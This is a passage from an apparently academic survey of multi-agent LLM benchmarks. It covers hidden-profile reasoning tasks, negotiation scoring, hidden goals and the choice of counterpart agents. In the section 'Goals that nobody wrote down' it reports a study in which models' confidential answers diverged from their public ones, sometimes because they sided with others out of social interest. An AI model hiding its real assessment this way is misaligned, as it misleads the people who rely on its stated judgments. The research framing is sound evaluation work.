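Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned hidden profiles into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel and North Hill up a driveway. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The first two clues rule out West City and the other two rule out East Town, which leaves North Hill. No single clue looks decisive, so each leader has to mention theirs without knowing why it matters.

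Li and colleagues wrote three tasks, adapted five from human studies and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 generated tasks that GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. The agents are not told whether the others have different facts. Each agent answers, discusses the problem with the others in short messages and then answers again.

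Across 15 models, agents answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with full information. The benchmark's tasks have three or four options, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. Discussion usually raised accuracy, but accuracy beforehand was very low because the shared facts point to a wrong answer.

The ratio makes it possible to compare groups that differ in how well they reason from complete information.

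| Group | Own facts only | After discussion | All facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 0.59 |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but people gained more from discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result of the 15 models, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Li and colleagues count a model as strong at collective reasoning if its ratio exceeds 0.4 and its full-information accuracy exceeds 80%. The second condition is sensible because a high ratio means little if the model can't solve the tasks even with all the facts.

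#### Where the facts get lost

Sharing was a much bigger problem than reasoning. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues changed how two models communicated.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts for two rounds, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
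| Every agent reveals all its facts in its opening message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, both models almost always used them correctly. The gains may differ in size on the full benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion, compared with only 17.3% on these 18 tasks.

Changing what the agents knew about one another also helped, but less. On the three hand-written tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Here the last column of the fact table affected the score although the facts stayed the same. A benchmark that warns its agents about the asymmetry tests whether they can exchange information. HiddenBench doesn't warn them, so it also tests whether they suspect they have something to exchange.

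When one of the four agents was an adversarial dissenter, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. Larger groups gained less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 35 percentage points, and groups of seven by less than one point. However, the larger groups had different tasks, and only five per group size, which weakens the evidence about the effect of size.

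*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) has each agent record a private answer in every round, publish an answer to the group, and choose which of its documents to share, if any. A difference between the private and public answers reveals withheld dissent, and the choice of document shows whether the agent passed on its evidence. With these records, researchers can distinguish an agent that never understood the evidence from one that changed its mind and kept quiet, which they can't do from the final vote.

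#### Newer models

The same weakness shows up in at least one much newer model. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on HiddenBench. The model was right 89.7% of the time when given every fact, but its groups voted correctly in only 24.6% of discussions. That is lower than the 35.9% it scored when it saw only the question and options. A text search found the private facts stated in full only 1.7% of the time. The search misses paraphrases, so the true rate of sharing is probably higher, but the groups' low accuracy suggests it isn't very high.

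*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-5.5 on a hidden-profile task and zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The scores move in steps of a third, which suggests they are based on very few votes. They show that success is possible but are weak evidence of which model is better.

In their map task, a guide with a marked route directs a follower who has to draw it. When the guide could watch the drawing, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 and Claude's from 0.45 to 0.61, but Qwen3.6's fell from 0.52 to 0.23. This comparison is reliable only if the results section labels the conditions correctly, because the setup section says the guide could already see the drawing in the baseline.

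### When the rare facts mislead

In a classic hidden profile, the private facts are also the useful ones. Imel and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose correctly 91% of the time when it saw only HiddenBench's private facts, which was better than when it saw all the facts. With only the shared facts, it scored 6%. An agent could therefore do well by distrusting the shared facts, without weighing any evidence.

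The CrossProfile benchmark varies who knows a fact independently of whether the fact is helpful, misleading or irrelevant. One task asks a hospital panel to choose a scanner supplier. Five facts support the right choice, three true but misleading facts favor a rival, and four are irrelevant, such as a supplier's apprenticeship scheme. Each group of facts can be shared or private, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the task. The benchmark has 60 such templates, for a total of 480 tasks, and versions of the same template differ only in who knows each fact.

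In an experiment by Imel and colleagues, scripted agents stated all their facts, and a separate model made a decision using only a selection of them. Selecting the facts that the fewest agents had stated led to the right answer 90–97% of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared. When the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones were private, the same rule led to the right answer only 18–40% of the time. On average, it did no better than selecting facts at random.

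Labels showing who had stated each fact also affected the deciding model's answers. In the classic arrangement, removing the labels from the full set of facts raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 73% to 97%. The model had apparently treated a fact stated by four agents as better supported, even though all four had received it in their prompts. Designers who want to test how well agents weigh evidence should therefore vary which agents hold the useful facts, and record whether each fact came from independent observation or a common source.

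### Private information that is hard to send

A HiddenBench clue fits in one sentence, so an agent that thinks of sharing it can easily do so. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, use private information that is too large to send in full. Two players cooperate in one of five games:

- In chess, each sees a different position from the same game, and they must work out which came earlier.
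- In COVR, each sees one photograph, and they answer a question about both.
- In MD3, one player describes a photograph and the other picks it from a set of six, or reports that there is no match.
- Tangram is the same task with four geometric shapes.
- In the name game, each has a table of people with details such as employer and favorite musician, and they look for the one person who appears in both tables.

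Each player gets 128 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The researchers divide this budget over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, so each player sends one long message in a two-turn game and many short ones in a 16-turn game. Private reasoning doesn't count toward the limit. More turns should never hurt, because the players could split their long messages into pieces. More turns should help if the players use the replies to decide what to say next.

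More turns usually didn't improve results. Eisenstein and colleagues ran five models on 1,000 examples of each game. In the two picture-matching games, every model did worse with more turns. On COVR, results stayed fairly flat. With more turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.5% to 58.8% when it reasoned before speaking, but rose from 53.2% to 59.3% when it didn't. In chess, the Gemini models improved somewhat without reasoning, while the non-Gemini models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash showed broadly similar trends.

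The picture-matching players often stopped too soon. On MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average, even when it was allowed 16 and prompted to be sure before answering. The decline therefore reflects when models choose to stop at least as much as how well they exchange information.

Scores improved substantially with more turns only in the name game, and mostly through luck, since the players tended to propose one person per turn until they found a match. With 16 turns, a program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Without this baseline, the rising scores would have looked like successful collaboration.

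Pairs of people got 86–91% correct on a similar photograph task, using about 60 words per conversation between them. They spoke aloud, had no length limit and chose among more pictures, so the comparison with the models is rough.

Eisenstein and colleagues also formalize what makes a game a good test of communication. A game has interactivity level 0 if the player who answers can exceed a chosen score without receiving a message, level 1 if one message of limited length is enough, level 2 if it takes two, and so on. They look for games that need at least two messages but could be solved by a single player with both sides' information. This adds a one-message control to the other two. A group that beats the no-communication control but not the one-message control has shown that it can summarize, but not that it can hold a useful conversation. The level depends on the model as well as the game,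 since a stronger model may fit everything that matters into one message.

### Leaks

All these comparisons assume that private information is private at the start. One common leak is the scenario text that everyone reads. If the shared description of a chair sale mentions that the seller is moving out tomorrow and needs the money, the buyer knows that waiting will probably bring the price down. A low price is then weak evidence that the buyer can discover the seller's situation.

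*SocialVeil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies partners who communicate badly, but it also tries to prevent such leaks in the scenarios it takes from SOTOPIA. GPT-4o rewrites each public description as one short sentence that keeps the general setting but removes roles, goals, target prices, amounts and specific responsibilities. The antique-chair scenario might become "Two people are talking on a patio about an old chair." Each agent still learns its own goal from its private instructions.

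But some of the deleted facts may belong in the shared text. A real buyer would see a $100 price tag, for example, and without it the two sides have to establish a starting point that SOTOPIA provided. The rewritten scenarios may therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to leaks, and their scores aren't directly comparable with SOTOPIA's. It would be safer to remove only the facts that the fact table marks as private.

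Designers can check for remaining leaks by giving a model one party's full prompt and asking it to guess the other party's private facts before anyone speaks. If it guesses the seller's limit within a few dollars much more often than it does with a bare description of a chair sale, the prompt is giving the limit away. This check also finds indirect clues that a search for the number 70 would miss, such as a profile that describes the seller as desperate for cash.

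## Hidden goals and hidden constraints

A hidden goal is an objective that no other party knows. Designers can check whether it has leaked only if they know exactly what it is, and an instruction such as "get a good price" is too vague for that. Benchmarks use "goal" for at least four different things, and a good score means something different for each.

| Kind of goal | Example from the chair sale | What a good score can show |
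|---|---|---|
| Target | The buyer hopes to pay $80 | Little more than following an instruction |
| Reservation value | The buyer should pay no more than $90 | Keeping to a limit under pressure, and winning a share of the surplus |
| Payoff table | The buyer has a value for every combination of price and payment date | Making trade-offs and, if the others' values are hard to guess, inferring their aims |
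| Side objective | One of two roommates buying the chair together secretly wants the purchase to fail | Acting on a secret instruction, and keeping it secret |

### Targets and limits

Suppose the buyer and seller of SOTOPIA's antique chair, whose goals are $80 and $90, settle on $85. If those numbers are targets, each party has missed by $5, but the sale may still be good for both. If they are strict limits, neither should have agreed, and ending the conversation politely without a sale would have been the correct result. That same ending would count as a failure if the numbers were targets.

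Zhou and colleagues' judge rates how fully an agent achieved its goal, so it must use one of these readings. The wording of goals also varies between scenarios. A car seller's goal in SOTOPIA is to get "no less than $3,400", which is clearly a floor, so an average over both scenarios combines two different measurements.

The simplest remedy is to state both a target and a limit. The buyer's instructions could give a target of $80 and a limit of $95, and the seller's a target of $90 and a limit of $75. Any price from $75 to $95 would then be acceptable to both, and the targets would only guide the bargaining. If the instructions give only a target, scores also depend on how ambitious a target the designer chose, since a purchase at $82 looks good against a target of $80 and poor against a target of $60.

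### Dividing the surplus

In the running example, the reservation values leave a surplus of $20, so a price of $84 gives the seller $14 (70%) and the buyer $6 (30%). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation and calls the range between the two reservation values the zone of possible agreement.

Measuring by surplus matters most when the bargaining zone is narrow. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) sets limits of $225,000 and $235,000 for one negotiation, so a $5,000 concession is only about 2% of the price but half of the $10,000 surplus.

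A reservation value usually comes from the best alternative to a deal, which negotiators call a BATNA. If the buyer can get an equally good chair across town for $90, paying more than $90 makes no sense. At $90 the buyer gains nothing, and *PieArena* (2026) points out that an indifferent party may reasonably prefer to leave because a deal brings risk and effort. Designers should therefore decide in advance whether a deal exactly at the limit counts as a success.

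Designers also need to decide what happens when a deal goes beyond the limit. The running example treats a purchase at $91 as a loss of one dollar, but Bergemann and colleagues define the utility of such a deal as minus infinity, which makes the limit a hard constraint. A single such deal would make the average utility minus infinity, so a benchmark with hard limits needs to report the violation rate separately, as they do.

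### A hidden constraint

Hidden constraints can concern more than price. Suppose the seller needs cash today, the buyer's wages arrive next week, and neither knows the other's situation. The limits of $70 and $90 stay the same, but whether a deal is acceptable also depends on when the buyer pays.

| What the seller needs | What the buyer has today | Deals both can accept |
|---|---|---|
| No particular payment date | Enough for any price | Any price from $70 to $90 |
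| The full price today | Nothing | None |
| The full price today | $75 | $70 to $75, all paid today |
| $30 today and the rest next week | $40 | Any price from $70 to $90, with $30 to $40 paid today |

If the buyer has no money, the two can agree on $80 and still have no workable deal, but a scoring rule based only on price would record an even split. If the buyer has $75, it gets at least 75% of the surplus from any workable deal, however badly it bargains. In the last version, a deposit solves the problem, but the parties are unlikely to think of it unless one of them explains why the payment date matters. This tests whether agents can discover a constraint. The version with no acceptable deal tests whether they recognize that they should stop.

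### Checking that a deal exists

Designers have to check whether each episode allows an agreement. When a buyer and a seller negotiate only over price, a deal is possible if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's. When there are several issues, designers can list every combination of terms and test each one against every party's limits and constraints. Without this check, they can't tell whether a negotiation failed because the agents bargained poorly or because no deal was possible.

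Impossible episodes are still useful if the scoring treats walking away as correct. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) classifies outcomes in roughly this way:

| Outcome | An acceptable deal exists | No acceptable deal exists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within everyone's limits | Correct | Cannot happen |
| Agreement outside someone's limits | Wrong deal | False agreement |
| The parties stop without a deal | Search failure | Correct |
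| Time runs out | Search failure | Search failure |

The bottom-right entry is strict but sensible, because an agent that haggles until the harness stops it hasn't recognized that the task is impossible.

A plain deal rate rewards agents for accepting bad deals. If 400 of 600 episodes have an acceptable deal, an agent that agrees to everything has a deal rate of 100%, although at least a third of its deals are mistakes. An agent that closes a deal in 94% of those 400 episodes and walks away from the other 200 has a deal rate of only 63%, but it handles 96% of all episodes correctly. Averaging surplus doesn't fully solve the problem. Walking away earns 0 in both kinds of episode, so the average doesn't show whether an agent sensibly refused a bad deal or missed a good one. Results for episodes with and without an acceptable deal should appear separately.

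Bergemann and colleagues used this mix of 400 and 200 episodes for each of 25 pairings of five models, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. When a deal was possible, a given model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. Some sellers did worse when no deal could satisfy both limits. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these episodes and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. As the buyer, o3 almost never broke its own limit in these episodes. These models are now old, and their prompts gave a procedure for checking each offer against the limit, so the low rates elsewhere partly reflect their ability to follow it.

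The same study shows what can happen when a score doesn't reward walking away. The untrained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made losing deals 4% of the time as a seller facing o3-mini in impossible episodes. After the researchers trained it on examples of negotiation, the rate fell to 0.25%. They then trained it further by trial and error, with a reward whose utility component was 0 both for walking away and for a losing deal, and the rate rose to 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward, which is plausible, although they didn't test a corrected one. The larger Qwen3-14B stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

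Newer models rarely make this mistake, at least against a scripted counterpart. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,800 price negotiations each, a third of them impossible. Twelve models never reached a false agreement, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached only one in its 600 impossible negotiations. The script never agreed to a price beyond its own limit, so only the tested model could make the error. Zhang and colleagues also record whether the model itself ended an impossible negotiation or whether it ended because the counterpart left or the round limit was reached.

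Every model except the much older GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the deals that were possible. But a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room to concede with each offer closed 99.9%, so closing deals took little skill. The models that closed at least 95% differed more in their average share of the surplus, which ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the model that closed the most deals, to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

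### Payoff tables and trade-offs

When each party has only a price limit, the two bargain over how to divide a fixed amount. A payoff table gives each party a value for every option on several issues, which can allow both to gain. Suppose payment today is worth an extra $8 to the chair's seller and costs the buyer $3 in inconvenience. A sale at $80, payable next week, gives each party $10. A sale at $77 today still gives the buyer $10 (90 − 77 − 3) but gives the seller $15 (77 − 70 + 8). To find the better deal, the agents have to learn that the seller cares more about the date than the buyer does.

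*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early benchmark based on this idea, adapted from a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a building project. They negotiate five issues, such as the site and the compensation for neighboring cities, and each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret number of points for each option. It values a deal by adding up its points for the chosen options, and it should refuse any deal that falls below its minimum total.

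One party proposes the project, and another funds it and holds a veto. The agents take 24 turns, seeing only the last six messages, and the proposer then proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder.

GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%, each with its best prompts. Raising the parties' minimums made the game harder by leaving fewer acceptable deals. Abdelnabi and colleagues also made some parties greedy or adversarial. A greedy party wanted as many points as possible but still preferred a deal to none. An adversarial party scored more if the negotiation collapsed, and its instructions suggested isolating one of the others.

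| Version of the game | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Base game, 55 acceptable deals by the original count | 81% |
| 30 acceptable deals | 65% |
| 17 acceptable deals | 30% |
| One greedy party that wants restrictions on the project | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |
| Adversary that chooses its own victim | 63% |
| Adversary with an assigned victim | 58% |

The greedy proposer did the most damage, which is expected because the proposer alone writes the final deal. Part of the drop with an adversary may come from the rules, since a deal then had to satisfy all five other parties, while the base game let the proposer leave out any one party except itself and the funder. Each version had only 20 runs, so the difference between 63% and 58% means little.

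The greedy and adversarial roles are side objectives, and success in them is mainly evidence that a model can turn a general instruction into suitable proposals. GPT-4 did this without guidance on which deals to propose, but GPT-3.5 could not. The games also tested whether agents kept their points secret. GPT-3.5 revealed scores or minimums in 25% of its public messages, and GPT-4 in none. Because the prompt prohibited this, the result shows instruction-following more than independent judgment about what to keep secret.

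#### The proposer alone

In the original study, GPT-4 could guess the other parties' preferred options 61% of the time before anyone spoke. This suggests a problem with the hidden goals, since some are easy to guess from a party's role. An environmental group, for example, can be expected to oppose damage to wildlife.

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the negotiation was necessary. GPT-4o Mini received the proposer's instructions and chose a final deal without hearing from anyone. It succeeded in 9 of 10 runs when it answered in one step, and in 8 of 10 when it reconsidered over six steps. The full six-party negotiation also succeeded in 8 of 10. A random proposal would succeed about 11% of the time, so the task required some reasoning, but the conversation did not measurably improve the success rate.

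Two features of the game help explain this. The other agents never vote, because the software accepts a deal for a party whenever it gives that party at least its minimum points, so they can influence the result only by persuading the proposer. Once a deal is acceptable, the parties also have little more to gain together. García and colleagues found that in 62 of the base game's acceptable deals, no party could do better without another doing worse.

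García and colleagues also found a bug in the original analysis code. The base game has 77 acceptable deals, not 55, so the counts for the harder versions may be wrong too. They conclude that the benchmark doesn't measure communication or negotiation. Ten runs per setup can't rule out a modest benefit from talking, and they did not test the adversarial games without communication. But anyone who interprets a high score as negotiation skill now needs to provide evidence for that. Designers who want payoff tables to test inference should give parties preferences that can't be guessed from their names, and include the proposer-only control from the start.

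### Guessing secrets and keeping them

The multi-party games test inference indirectly, through the final deal, whereas *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests it with explicit questions. Its 1,225 scenarios come from 245 templates drawn from film and television scripts, with identifying details removed and each template filled with five different sets of characters. People checked that the goals were achievable and clear enough to judge. In 363 of the scenarios, at least one character has private information, and after a conversation of about 15 turns the other agents answer multiple-choice questions about it. They are supposed to infer the answers without directly asking for the information.

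GPT-4o answered 76.9% of these questions correctly, the best result of 11 models. In a separate test on a sample of the questions, it scored 62% from the scenario description alone, so its skill at drawing out information in conversation accounts for only about 15 percentage points of its score. Llama-2-13b scored 28.6% after conversing and 35% in the description-only test.

Mou and colleagues measure secrecy as one minus the rate at which other agents guess the secret. This has a similar flaw, because even if a character never mentioned its secret, GPT-4o would still guess it about 62% of the time. A better measure of what the character gave away would be how much higher the guess rate is with a conversation than without one.

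AgentSense states goals, such as resolving a dispute, in plain sentences. The participants and outside models judge whether each character achieved its goals. The characters' own judgments are unreliable. Llama-2-7b judged that it had achieved 83% of its goals, while a majority of three outside models put the figure at 56%.

An agent can also infer a counterpart's aims but fail to use them well. Zhang and colleagues separate inference from use by giving the agent extra information in otherwise identical episodes. In one condition, the agent receives the best possible estimate of the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude, calculated from the conversation so far. In another, it receives the true values. They then measure how much each condition closes the gap between the agent's performance and that of a calculated near-optimal strategy.

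The estimate closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, while the true values more than closed it. The model could act well when it knew the values for certain, but it gained little from a good estimate. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either, so better inference alone would not have helped it. A payoff or surplus score alone doesn't show which of these two weaknesses a model has.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

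An agent may have a goal even if its prompt doesn't give it one. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a yes-or-no decision about a promotion, support for a bill or the submission of a manuscript. The prompts described the agents' jobs and their relationship, but never told them to agree, persuade or win. In each round, each agent gave a public answer, which its counterpart read, and a confidential one, which neither agent was shown later.

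Some versions added facts that made it useful for one agent to agree with the other, such as a debt to a sponsor or a coming grant application. Others added facts that strengthened the position the agent's job already favored. Across ten models and 750 runs, the first agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of rounds with no added facts, 0.5% when the facts supported its own position, and 39.9% when they favored agreement. Extra background alone doesn't cause the split, since the rate stayed low when the added facts supported the agent's own position.

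When the facts favored agreement, the split appeared in about 9% of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6, 60–67% for GPT-5.4 and more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one promotion discussion, the agent said privately that it had sided with the committee out of regard for its sponsor, although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this pattern latent objective emergence, in which an agent organizes its answers around a social aim that its instructions never state.

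They treat the confidential answer as another output for a different audience, not as the model's true belief. An offer of confidentiality might also lead the model to invent a private disagreement. The low rate without added facts shows that the offer rarely does this by itself, but it still could when the prompt supplies a motive.

Background details in a benchmark, such as personas, can compete with the goal being scored. Suppose the buyer of the chair is also the seller's landlord and will soon decide whether to renew the lease. A seller who accepts $72 looks like a weak negotiator, but may be sensibly taking less money to keep the landlord's goodwill. The designers could put a value on that goodwill in the seller's payoff table, or run the same sale between strangers. If the seller gets $82 from a stranger and $72 from the landlord, the relationship explains the low price better than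 a lack of bargaining skill does. Agents may also deceive others to reach a hidden goal, which is a matter for scoring conduct.

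## Counterparts: who the agent is tested with

A seller may accept less from a landlord than from a stranger because of the buyer's role. Which model plays the buyer also matters, even if the role and instructions stay the same, so designers have to choose counterparts carefully.

### Kinds of counterpart

Designers can choose among six kinds of counterpart.

| Counterpart | Control | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
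|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the focal agent | Little, since it changes whenever the agent does | High only where copies will meet in use | Low | Good, but every agent faces a different opponent |
| Another model | Some, through its prompt and settings | High for dealings between AI agents | Low to moderate | Good until the provider changes or retires the model |
| Scripted program | Complete | Low in open conversation | Very low | Exact |
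| Trained population | Some, through the rewards used in training | Depends on the behaviors trained | High to build, low to run | Good if the researchers keep the weights |
| Simulated user (a model told to act as a customer, say) | Some, through its prompt | Unknown until compared with people | Low | As for any other model |
| Person | Little | Highest for claims about people | High | Poor, since people tire, learn and differ |

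A scripted counterpart makes it easiest to compare two agents, because it gives the same reply to the same offer. But agents can exploit a simple rule. If a scripted seller lowers its price by $3 after every refusal until it reaches $70, the buyer's best strategy is to keep refusing. Nothing the buyer says about the chair affects the price, so the test can't measure persuasion.

People are the most expensive counterparts. *PieArena*, a benchmark built on business-school negotiation cases, collected 167 sessions between people and more than 25,000 negotiations between language-model agents. Most benchmarks will also have far fewer human sessions, which are most useful for checking whether tests with cheaper counterparts give the right results.

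### Recording the exact counterpart

To repeat a test, another laboratory needs the counterpart's exact model version, not just a name such as "GPT-4.1", because providers update models and retire old ones. It also needs the full prompt, including the counterpart's private information. The report should also list any tools or extra reasoning the counterpart could use and say whether it remembers earlier episodes.

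The counterpart's behavior varies more at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model pick less likely words more often. At temperature 0, a seller tends to answer the same message in nearly the same way, so repeated runs mostly test the buyer against one pattern of replies. A higher temperature exposes the buyer to more of what the seller might do, but the benchmark then needs more runs for an equally precise average.

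Both an agent's model and its prompt can affect how well it negotiates. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent AI agents to trade books on their behalf. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. That finding depends on which models and instructions they tried, so it doesn't show that prompts are unimportant. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people designed prompts for negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, established principles of human negotiation still affected how well the agents did.

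In the negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues, every model received advice on opening offers and concessions, so the results for "o3 as seller" describe o3 with that advice. As seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation value, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. A seller with a one-line prompt might behave quite differently.

### When self-play picks the wrong agent

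Self-play needs no second model. It is the right test for agents that will work with copies of themselves, but its results can be misleading about how well they work with anyone else.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar partner C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 75 | 70 |

A leads by 15 points in self-play, but B leads by 30 when each is paired with C. Perhaps A treats silence as agreement. Copies of A do the same and finish quickly, but C waits for an explicit yes that A never gives. B confirms each step, which takes slightly longer in self-play but works with almost any partner.

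Which agent is better depends on its partners. If a fraction q of an agent's partners are copies of itself and the rest are like C, A averages 90q + 40(1 − q) and B averages 75q + 70(1 − q). A is therefore the better choice only if copies make up more than two thirds of its partners.

Researchers recognized this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka, Kraus and colleagues (2010) asked how an agent could work with teammates it had never met and with whom it had agreed nothing in advance, a problem called ad hoc teamwork. To compare two candidate agents, they proposed replacing one member of a competent team with each candidate in turn, then comparing the teams' scores over many tasks and sets of teammates.

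Zero-shot coordination is a closely related problem, in which separately trained agents have to cooperate at their first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained in self-play can settle on any of the nine and get 1 when it plays with its copy. Two agents trained separately will usually settle on different levers. If each is equally likely to pick any of the nine, they match one time in nine and get about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so players who both look for the lever that differs can choose it and get 0.9.

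#### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a large benchmark in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. The benchmark has more than 80 test scenarios, each combining a game world with a background population, a set of agents that the benchmark's designers trained in advance. Developers can train their own agents in the game world, but those agents encounter the background population only in the test. The score is the average reward of the developers' agents.

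In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority and the background agents are visitors, and in others the roles are reversed. The two cases test different things. In a shared orchard, for example, agents that pick slowly may do well as the majority, because enough trees survive, but get almost nothing as a minority among others who strip the trees.

The 2024 Concordia contest, run in the text environment of the same name, tested language-model agents with held-out partners. It used mixed-motive scenarios, in which the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. These ranged from haggling to collective action, where everybody gains if enough people contribute but each would rather let the others do it. The submitted agents had to find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive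 Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that they fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The models used are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. They do suggest that cooperation takes more than one skill, since agents that found a mutually good price could still fail to hold a group to its agreement.

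#### Controlling only some of the seats

In both ad hoc teamwork and Melting Pot, the agents under test fill some places and fixed policies, meaning agents whose behavior rules don't change during the study, fill the rest. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for training in hidden-role games. The model being trained controls one player, whose role varies from game to game, and language models that receive no further training control the others. The trained player's reward is 1 if its side wins and 0 otherwise.

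Because the other players stay fixed, a lasting rise in the win rate should come from the trained model. But one player controls only part of the result. In Werewolf, for example, a good accusation achieves nothing if the rest of the village votes for someone else. The win rates also moved around a lot. The average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon, while in Werewolf it reached 0.88 at one point and ended at 0.38.

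Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a skill that doesn't require cooperation from the others. They showed the model part of a game's transcript and asked it who was on which side. Training on this task raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. This kind of measure is useful alongside the win rate in a benchmark with one controlled seat. A model that guesses well but rarely wins may have trouble persuading its teammates, or it may have bad teammates, and replacing them would show which.

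Results against fixed policies also don't show how the model would do with unfamiliar players. It trained against the same kind of opponents throughout, so its rewards may have risen partly because it learned their habits.

### Five models as buyers and sellers

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations at Yale in which every pairing of the five models bargained over the same listings, which makes the results especially informative about opponents. The table gives the buyer's average percentage of the surplus when a deal was possible and the two sides reached one.

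| Buyer | Seller: o3 | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seller: GPT-4.1 | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seller: DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 24.3 |

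The opponent mattered slightly more than the agent. The gap between the best and worst buyer was 23 percentage points when averaged over sellers, while the gap between the easiest and hardest seller was 27 points when averaged over buyers. In the chair sale, which has a $20 surplus, o3 would pay about $78 to DeepSeek-V3 and about $84 to a copy of itself if it got the same shares.

Self-play ranks the buyers poorly. The self-play shares, on the diagonal, put DeepSeek-V3 first with 48.5% and o3 fourth with 32.3%. But o3 has the highest average share and is the best buyer against every seller except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its self-play share is low because it faces the toughest seller in the group, itself. In a sale, a self-play share shows how a model's buyer and seller versions divide the money, so a model could raise its buyer share by becoming a worse seller.

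Self-play is more useful for testing whether two copies of a model can reach a deal. Two copies of o3 did so in 99.3% of the episodes where a deal was possible, so its hard bargaining rarely led to deadlock. When o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, the rate was 96.0%.

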